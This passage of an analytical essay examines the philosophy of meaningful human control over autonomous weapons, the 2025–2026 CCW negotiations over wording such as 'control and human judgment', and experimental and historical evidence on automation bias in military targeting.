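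Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the process to include everything that leads to a strike: commanders, operators, software and sensors. Each of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions then becomes a condition for meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

The *tracking* condition replaces responsiveness to reasons. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices separate the human from the effect. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, your belief that children are in a building tracks the truth if you would hold it if they were there and not if they weren't. A weapon system must track in this way both the facts and what people would want done about them, so if children are present and this is a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire.

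A system can give the right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without making mistakes. It did this by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfection, though, and accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be.

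The *tracing* condition replaces ownership. At least one human who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet two requirements:

- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of what it does.

The same person has to meet both conditions, but need not be in control at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

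Suppose an army has an anti-tank weapon that detects vehicles by their shape, noise and vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The commander wants to destroy tanks and spare civilians. The army launches the weapon near a village, and it hits a bulldozer and kills the driver.

The strike fails the tracking condition because nothing in the system could respond to the overriding reason not to attack the bulldozer. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. If the commander was well trained, knew about the weakness and launched because he believed that the nearby building site was closed, the strike meets this condition, since he understood the weapon and knew that he would have to answer for a mistake.

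The reverse can happen with a better weapon, one that nearly always recognises bulldozers but mistakes this one for a tank because of a load of pipes on top. Tracking allows for some error, so the weapon may well pass. Suppose, though, that the programmers know when it tends to fail but consider its use the army's business, while the commander knows that he is answerable but, for lack of training, believes that it never fails. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the strike fails tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard this kind of split as a genuine responsibility gap, although everyone means well and somebody knows the weapon's limits. Better training for commanders could close it without any change to the weapon. However, their wording leaves it unclear whether a commander was "in a position to understand" a problem mentioned on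 page 200 of the manual.

Neither condition requires a live operator. The cruder weapon can meet both if a well-trained commander launches it into a stretch of desert where the only heavy vehicles are tanks, even though nobody can stop it after launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that changing the environment can improve tracking, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. An operator who must approve every strike but presses the button by reflex whenever a light comes on does not help meet either condition, because they wouldn't notice a reason to hold fire and may not know what the weapon can do.

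They didn't conclude that the autonomous weapons of 2018 were acceptable. They thought that a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured setting would fail. They also doubted that official targeting procedures would be enough. A procedure can require generals to assess a weapon without making them able to do so. They cited the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the staff can switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

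### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a hospital because he thinks enemy observers are on the roof. The designers have given the weapon a list of protected buildings it will not attack, and the law of the commander's country forbids the strike. The weapon tracks the reasons of the designers and legislators if it aborts, and the commander's if it attacks.

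Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may disregard its operator and still be under meaningful human control, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain. For self-driving cars, they give the traffic rules priority over a driver's interpretation of them. The natural equivalent for weapons is to give the law of war priority over the commander.

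This fits badly with another of their cases, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law to carry out an unlawful attack. They say that both conditions, tracking and tracing, hold because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons. But if the law determines which reasons are relevant, the attack fails the tracking condition. Accepting that result seems better, since we can still blame the commander, who understood the weapon and chose the crime. But then tracking isn't necessary for blame. It is mostly tracing that prevents a responsibility gap, while tracking makes the weapon less likely to kill the wrong people.

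Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who disagree about the right norms will also disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. The tracking condition therefore cannot settle a moral dispute between a commander, a designer and the public. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also finds an ambiguity in the account and tries to resolve it.

It is also hard to measure whether a system meets the conditions. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car. In every automated trial, the car headed for a collision with a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This is some evidence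 about how well the car tracked the driver's intentions, but little about how well it tracked the reasons of regulators or manufacturers, which George and colleagues distinguish from the driver's. A driver may also feel in control of a dangerous car. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

### Behaviour that nobody can foresee

Many modern systems learn from examples, and nobody can read off the rules they have learned. Matthias thinks statistics cannot make up for this. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, a particular lift could still make an error, so he considers the figure useless for deciding who is responsible. This standard is too strict, because we hold artillery officers responsible even though they also know only how widely shells scatter.

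Tracing requires somebody to know what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how often, and under what conditions. A success rate alone isn't enough, since the people who tested the wolf software could have measured an excellent one and still not expected the software to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. But if the software stays fixed after testing, people can look for such weaknesses and avoid using the weapon where they matter.

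If a weapon continues to learn after launch, its tests describe a version that no longer exists. If nobody can understand what it has become, it fails the tracing condition and armies should not use it. They can keep an autonomous weapon and switch off its learning. Matthias considered it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, but he was thinking of lifts, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration.

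### Does tracking ask too much?

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Wood also excludes weapons that learn in the field. He thinks some readings of meaningful human control require things we have no reason to want. He calls certain versions a "ban in disguise" because they make control a condition for using autonomous weapons, but define control so that a human must approve or supervise the weapons' attacks. This would prohibit missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Wood attributes the view to Human Rights Watch and Article 36. Human Rights Watch does want a ban, but says so openly. The charge fits Article 36 less well, since it doesn't insist that someone approve or supervise every strike.

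Wood objects to tracking with the example of a smart thermostat that senses how warm you feel and adjusts your office accordingly. You are wearing a thick sweater, so it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. The thermostat didn't respond to the moral reason for keeping the room warm, but Wood insists that you had meaningful control over it and simply forgot about your colleague. Similarly, a soldier who fires blindly into the air has control over the rifle but uses it criminally. Wood adds that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons.

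Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the user is part of the system, so the thermostat doesn't need information about the colleague if you have it and can change the setting. This only weakens the objection, because there was no such response in Wood's case and it still seems odd to say that you lacked control. Wood is asking whether someone controlled the tool, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are asking whether anything in the whole system would have responded to a reason to stop.

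The two accounts differ on whether the commander had meaningful control when the cruder weapon struck the bulldozer. For Wood, the trained commander had it and took a risk that turned out badly, while for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven he lacked it because the weapon could not respond to the reason for sparing the driver. An advantage of Wood's account is that a competent commander cannot escape blame by claiming he lacked control. But it also makes the requirement much easier to meet. A competent officer who launches the weapon beside a busy building site would meet it, so other rules, such as distinction, have to forbid the launch.

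Wood replaces tracking with the question of whether a machine extends a person's will. A commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, knows the weapon's weaknesses and sets the limits accordingly is using a "will-extending" system, even if nobody can intervene after launch. An analyst who defers to software that recommends targets is using a "will-offloading" system and lacks meaningful control, even though a human makes the final choice. Wood therefore agrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that meaningful control doesn't require someone to supervise the weapon and isn't guaranteed by giving a person the final decision. He assumes throughout that the people who use these weapons act in good faith.

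### Large organisations and the moral gambit

Some philosophers deny that autonomous weapons create a special problem of responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve it. Many people contribute to what an army does, and the hierarchy already distributes responsibility among them, so we don't need one culprit who controlled everything. Investigators of a plane crash may likewise find that the pilot, the mechanics and the designers each contributed to it.

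This is a good reply to the demand for a single culprit, but it is less convincing as a claim that the responsibility gap is no wider than in any large organisation. An army that gives a task to a soldier rather than a machine adds a person who can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. Whether the remaining officers, engineers and officials can bear the soldier's share of responsibility depends on what they knew and what they could have changed, and the hierarchy alone doesn't guarantee either.

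Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes a proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard that armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if a human has accepted responsibility beforehand for any of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. In this "moral gambit", as they call it, the person hopes that nothing terrible will happen but agrees to answer for it if it does. Chomanski notes that they also propose institutional safeguards.

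Agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does resembles the coin toss in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because someone who knowingly relies on an unpredictable process makes the result their own. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the commander, since the commander has agreed to the risk. But the agreement must be free and informed. An officer may sign because their career depends on it, and if nobody can say what the weapon might do, the officer doesn't know what they are accepting.

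Taking responsibility for an autonomous weapon does not give it the ability to respond to reasons. At best, the officer who does so satisfies the tracing condition of meaningful human control but not the tracking condition. Taking responsibility also does not make the launch permissible, because the civilians who bear most of the risk have not consented to it. The officer would still need good evidence that the weapon is reliable enough for the place where it will operate.

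## How governments word the requirement

Governments found it easier to agree about responsibility than about control. In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that "human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that any use complies with the law. The principles also include a responsible chain of human command and control.

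Under this wording, an army could launch the radar-hunting munition anywhere existing law allowed, as long as somebody in the chain of command answered for it. Good programming could count as human-machine interaction, so Crootof's imaginary State Z, which considers programming sufficient control, could accept every principle. The principles also do not close a responsibility gap, because declaring that humans remain responsible does not make it fair to blame an officer who had no way of knowing what the weapon would do.

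### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

By 2025 the expert group's drafts included the word "control", in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records how governments defended and attacked the phrase at an online meeting that May. Austria and Belgium would have preferred stronger language with the word "meaningful", while Australia accepted the phrase as a compromise. Brazil called it elegant, because the control needed depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings.

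The phrase probably won support because it sets no single level of control. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must reach, which worries states whose guns shoot down missiles faster than anyone can react. "Context-appropriate" lets them argue that very little supervision is appropriate for such a gun. "Judgment" also brings the phrase closer to the American wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

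The United States, Russia and Israel still opposed the term. American delegates objected that it was new, that humanitarian law contained no such requirement, and that governments understood it differently. They wanted the group to spell out existing rules and specific measures instead. Russia called the term subjective and unrelated to international law, but accepted that people can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of use, or by deactivating it. The drafts listed mostly these same measures. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods.

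The Americans had a point about interpretation, because South Africa and Australia define control differently. South Africa defines control as direct operation of the weapon and oversight throughout targeting, and judgement as the higher decision about whether and how to use it. Australia includes testing the weapon and setting its parameters in control, and defines judgement as the commander's decision to use it in a given operation. The crew who launch the munition at sea and cannot recall it exercise judgement under either definition. They have control in Australia's sense, because they set the search box and the half-hour limit, but probably not in South Africa's.

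Varella also reports a different worry from Human Rights Watch, which said that the level of human control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around". If a navy needs less control over weapons in an empty sea, it may buy munitions that nobody can call back. Human Rights Watch expects such weapons to spread or be misused once they exist.

### The draft of December 2025

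Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), kept revising a "rolling text" as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025, and paragraphs 6 and 7 of its third part deal with control. According to paragraph 6, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, in particular humanitarian law. Control is therefore a means of obeying the law, and the paragraph does not support the view that a human should choose the target out of respect for the people killed.

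Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the third part because the third part covers obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suits both governments that want a new rule and those that deny existing law contains one.

Paragraph 7 lists five measures through which states "should", rather than must, ensure this judgement and control.

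Measure A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. A human has to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, but the measure sets no time for this, so an officer could do it hours before launch. Human Rights Watch thinks the person using the weapon has to judge proportionality at the time of the attack.

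The same measure ends with "due regard for ethical considerations". Due regard is a duty to consider something, and people can consider an objection and overrule it. A commander has probably complied if they ask whether it is wrong to let a machine pick which sailors die, decide that it isn't and launch the munition.

Measure B requires that those responsible for using the weapon can "adequately" anticipate and control its effects. Armed forces are to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The munition at sea easily meets this requirement because it hits at most one radar, in a small area, within half an hour. The limits are the same over the town, but the crew cannot anticipate what will be next to the radar. A separate paragraph prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires,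 and this probably rules out the launch over the town.

Measure C is meant to stop the weapon from "significantly" changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Acheson reports some concern about the word "significantly". If machine learning caused a munition in flight to accept slightly weaker matches with its library of radar signals, the rule might allow the change, even though nobody had tested the munition in that state.

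Under measure D, people must be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it must destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that nobody can deactivate still meets the requirement if it destroys itself when its time limit expires.

Measure E restricts the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the second limit would rule out weapons that target people, since soldiers aren't objects. Human Rights Watch asked for a separate prohibition on targeting people, so it evidently did not rely on that reading.

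On the whole, the December draft would permit the launch at sea, which Amoroso and Tamburrini's default forbids. The draft gives no figures for area or time, so it does not settle cases in between. If a munition circles for twelve hours over a coast with a few fishing harbours, governments could disagree in good faith about whether anyone can "adequately" anticipate its effects.

Human Rights Watch also complained that the draft told states to ensure human judgement and control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack them. It also criticised the chair for deleting an earlier line requiring the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them.

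### The argument over word order

On 7 July 2026 the chair circulated a draft final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the group's documents. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, describes its contents. Paragraphs 31 to 34 contained the prohibitions, including one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Paragraph 36 set out four measures on human judgement and control. Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered the weapon's whole life, including tests in realistic and variable conditions. Paragraph 39(c) restored the four qualities that Human Rights Watch had found missing in December, now as requirements for how the weapon operates and functions.

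The restriction to military objects had gone, and the ICRC wanted it back as a limit to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Unlike a military radar, the bus is a lawful target only because of how it is being used, and it may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

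The ICRC also proposed to prohibit weapons that people trigger by their presence. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Without this prohibition, the July draft would permit a sentry gun that shoots people if its users could comply with the general rules.

When the group met at the end of August, the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, shows why delegates debated the order of the words. Israel said the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates. The British delegate said human mechanisms were only one part of the control that compliance might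 require, and that the critical thing was to maintain human *judgement*. On that view, software that stops a munition from leaving its search box is a form of control, even though no human is operating it.

Greece preferred the old word order but could accept the new one, because the text made clear that humans exercise control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged delegates to link the word "human" to both nouns.

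The chair's new wording also allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural". Another proposal, apparently Ireland's, was that people should remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore replied that nobody could meaningfully intervene in the few seconds that an air defence gun has to stop an incoming threat, and that the proposal seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy. Singapore is right about the gun, but a single sentence for all autonomous weapons also has to cover a munition that circles for hours, and the gun is no reason to give up the ability to recall that munition.

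Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC agreed and regarded the measures as a minimum. It pointed out that they were already mild, since they set no maximum area or time. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations and wanted states to choose among them according to the circumstances. Under Canada's reading, a navy might not need a time limit if the search box was small and empty enough. The ICRC's reading would require limits on both area and time, though either could be generous.

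### What the group adopted

Delegates were still negotiating on the last evening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair proposed to stop the clock. This is presumably why the report is officially dated Friday 4 September, although the group finished after midnight. The table compares three versions, and its information on the last two cuts comes from Human Rights Watch.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
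|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Included | Removed |

Human Rights Watch reports that the group also removed references to design and development and narrowed the text's scope from all international law to humanitarian law. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told a later meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Reuters reports that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment.

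The loss of predictability and explainability probably matters most in practice. Presenting the report, the chair said that its risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. An army therefore still has to know what its weapon will probably do, but may not have to know why. Good test results could meet this requirement even if the weapon recognises tanks by some accidental feature of the test site, as the software in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example recognised wolves by the snow. Requiring explainability would have given someone a reason to look for that feature before a war, and requiring traceability would have made it easier to find out afterwards who should have known about it.

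The reference to ethics was weaker to begin with, and removing it takes few duties away from a commander. But it was the only part of the December draft's two paragraphs on control that let a government object on non-legal grounds.

The December draft had also required states to take its rules into account when they *design and develop* weapons. Such references have since been removed, so the text now mainly concerns the use of weapons. Additional Protocol I still requires its parties to review new weapons during development. Turkey's closing statement shows that the group's text also covered legal reviews.

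It is less clear how much the group narrowed the applicable law. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said the requirement was to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be wider than Human Rights Watch's summary suggests. During the talks, Israel had objected that a general reference to international law might bring in obligations from other fields. Panama and Bangladesh wanted to keep the reference because human rights law and criminal law can also apply. These laws bind states even if the text omits them, but the omission may matter in practice when police forces acquire such weapons. The ICRC warns of this because human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

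### The same words, read differently

Turkey joined the consensus but put its own reading on record. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant direct control. On Turkey's reading, a weapon may carry out functions by itself, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Turkey added that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

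The ICRC agrees with Turkey that control is not a new standard, but it draws a very different conclusion. It told the group that existing law already requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself, and it therefore considers the measures compulsory. The United States and Australia see control as a means of complying with the law, not as a separate duty. Austria argued in 2025 that a new technology calls for a new concept and that states are supposed to make new rules.

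These readings lead to different results for the munition at sea. If control is only a means of complying with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, a crew that already complies with them owes nothing more. If control is a separate duty, other governments could object to an otherwise lawful launch, for example because nobody can recall the munition. The adopted text allows both readings, so Turkey could accept all of its wording on control and still deny that it had accepted a new obligation.

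Russia welcomed the report at a September meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, where the CCW's parties would decide what to do with it. Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, insisted that states should decide its forms and methods, and saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. China also welcomed the report and supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the convention, but in its short statement, recorded in the same United Nations transcript, it did not say how much control it wants.

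### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the Review Conference would make the rolling text the basis for negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By September 2026, Human Rights Watch reports, the number had risen to 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

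Governments disagreed about the timetable for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also called for a one-year mandate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the CCW committee, with fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end.

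Meanwhile, states took the question to the UN General Assembly, where they vote and no single government has a veto. A resolution from its 2025 session reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

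The 163 states voted for a sentence that mentions only "an instrument", which could be non-binding, though people often treat them as supporters of a treaty. Three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower number for binding rules. The 98 are probably a better measure of support for a treaty, but a large majority of the world's governments still wanted negotiations of some kind.

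The Review Conference ran from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate. Instead, the expert group has two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which draws on AP, says the aim is a possible accord by 2028 and reports that advocates blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for resisting stronger language.

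The mandate leaves the legal status of the instrument open, as did the resolution that the 163 states supported. They differ most clearly in their choice of verb, since "negotiate" suggests that governments are bargaining over something they intend to adopt, whereas experts can "elaborate" a text that no government has agreed to accept. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the conference's failure to agree to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

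The CCW last produced a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war. If the experts recommend a new one in 2028, either the United States or Russia could block it alone.

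## How human control weakens in use

Whatever wording governments agree on by 2028, the people who apply it will often be hurried, tired and dependent on software. An army can write every element of meaningful human control into its manuals and still kill the wrong people because an officer approved a target that nobody had properly checked. Some of these weaknesses already appear in air strikes that use no autonomous weapons.

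### Who controls an air strike

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose and attack targets, describes such a strike in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons*, which gives her own views. An F-16 must bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, with bombs that steer themselves by GPS to a set of coordinates. The mission is an illustration, but her research draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

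Most of the decisions come before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine the compound and approve it as a target. The pilot then receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, weapon recommendations, the aim points and the weather forecast.

In the air, the pilot works through a cycle that armed forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Finding* the compound means flying to where the bombs can reach it. *Fixing* it should mean identifying it positively, but the pilot cannot see through the cloud and has to trust the aircraft's systems and the people who approved the target. *Tracking* takes little effort because buildings don't move. In the *target* phase, attackers normally consider the law and the risk to civilians, but here the staff have already done so and the pilot only has to load the coordinates.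 If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask for approval in flight. To *engage*, the pilot presses the release switch at the computer's prompt. Afterwards the pilot may be able to *assess* only whether the bombs hit, and others have to find out what effect the bombs had.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The bombs are not autonomous, because people chose the exact coordinates, but anyone who looked only at the cockpit would see something close to Article 36's example of a person pressing a button when prompted by a computer. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, most of whom act long before the bombs are released, and that we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions. Ekelhof therefore argues that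 meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

This is a good objection to definitions that look only at the operator, but it is less effective against Roff and Moyes, who also include what people do before and after an attack. According to an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, even Moyes's earliest version did not require physical control over the weapon.

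Distributed control has its own weakness because everyone can rely on someone else. If the analysts have confused two buildings, the legal adviser may give a sound opinion based on the wrong facts, and the pilot will accurately bomb the wrong building. Information also goes out of date between approval and weapon release. If a family takes shelter in the target compound after the strike is approved, the people who approved it won't know and the pilot can't see them. In strikes on unexpected targets, the pilot gets only the information needed to carry out the strike and may not even know the type of target.

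### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead anyone in this chain to trust a machine too readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of this bias. In an error of *commission*, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms that a lorry is a rocket launcher because the software has labelled it as one. In an error of *omission*, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

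People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. In this case, requiring humans to make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

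People can become worse at checking software as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more checking errors with automation that is consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen five hundred correct identifications has little reason to look hard at the next one. This is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want a human in place to catch the rare disastrous mistake.

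Speed makes checking harder too. Devitt (2023) points out in *Meaningful Human Command* that training can speed up habitual reactions but not careful deliberation. Very slow systems cause a different problem, because someone supervising an underwater drone on a long, uneventful voyage will stop paying attention. Devitt also thinks operators who can't keep up may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, so that nobody can blame them.

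The UN expert group's draft of May 2025 told states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, and nearly sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration that recommends training against it. Experiments provide some evidence on whether training could help.

### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers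 randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. However, their curve shows how often people changed their answers, which is sensible when the AI is right and they were wrong. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of the participants were in the bottom third of the scale of AI background.

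Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and after AI advice the increase was about 3.5 percentage points. Time pressure may have contributed, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had also attended university and were no older than 25. Except for the practice scores, the results in the table come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's answer.

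| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, out of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, out of rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, out of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the other group to make a mistake by following the AI. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The percentages probably understate how easy both groups were to mislead, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore could not be misled.

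The alarming figure in the last row probably means little, because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they *changed* their answer to match it. Someone who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, therefore seems to count as having rejected its advice. If such cases were not included, the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations, since the AI was right in about half the rounds.

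The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Trusting tested software more is sensible if an army tests it well and reports the results honestly. In the experiment, this trust brought no benefit because the advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others.

It's hard to say how far these results carry over to war. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The AI was wrong half the time, so the experiment cannot show how cadets would behave after months with software that is nearly always right. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. The public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from growing familiarity with AI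 rather than from military training.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friends from enemies. They say an error by an automated decision aid set off a cascade of human and machine failures, and that the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made this possible.

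The Patriot crews, often cited as an example of automation bias, may not have been unusually credulous. If their organisation had made the automated settings the default, they may simply have done what it expected. Kahn and colleagues note that when procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for them are at fault. Horowitz and Kahn's short account doesn't establish what each crew knew or how long they had to decide, so it cannot show how much the operators were to blame. In any case, the crews lacked the accurate information that definitions of meaningful human control require.

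### Software that recommends targets

Much of the recent reporting concerns software that only recommends targets and so is not an autonomous weapon. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that such software still reduces human control, because it determines what people pay attention to and leaves them few options. Her examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to make finding and engaging targets three times faster. The software searches the sensor data and gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The crew still decide whether to fire, but they may never look at anything the software left out.

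Israel's Lavender is the most controversial system of this kind. Israeli forces have used it in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, think this was probably incorrect. They say its use instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

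Even if they are right, this doesn't show that people controlled the individual strikes. Suppose commanders accept as a target anyone the software rates as at least 90% likely to be a combatant. If the ratings are accurate and a thousand people are rated at exactly 90%, about a hundred of them are not combatants. The commanders have made an important decision, but they know nothing about any particular person on the list. Whether anyone notices the hundred mistakes depends on the later review, and above all on whether the reviewers have evidence that the software hasn't used. A reviewer who sees only the software's data could spend an hour on each name and still miss most of the mistakes.

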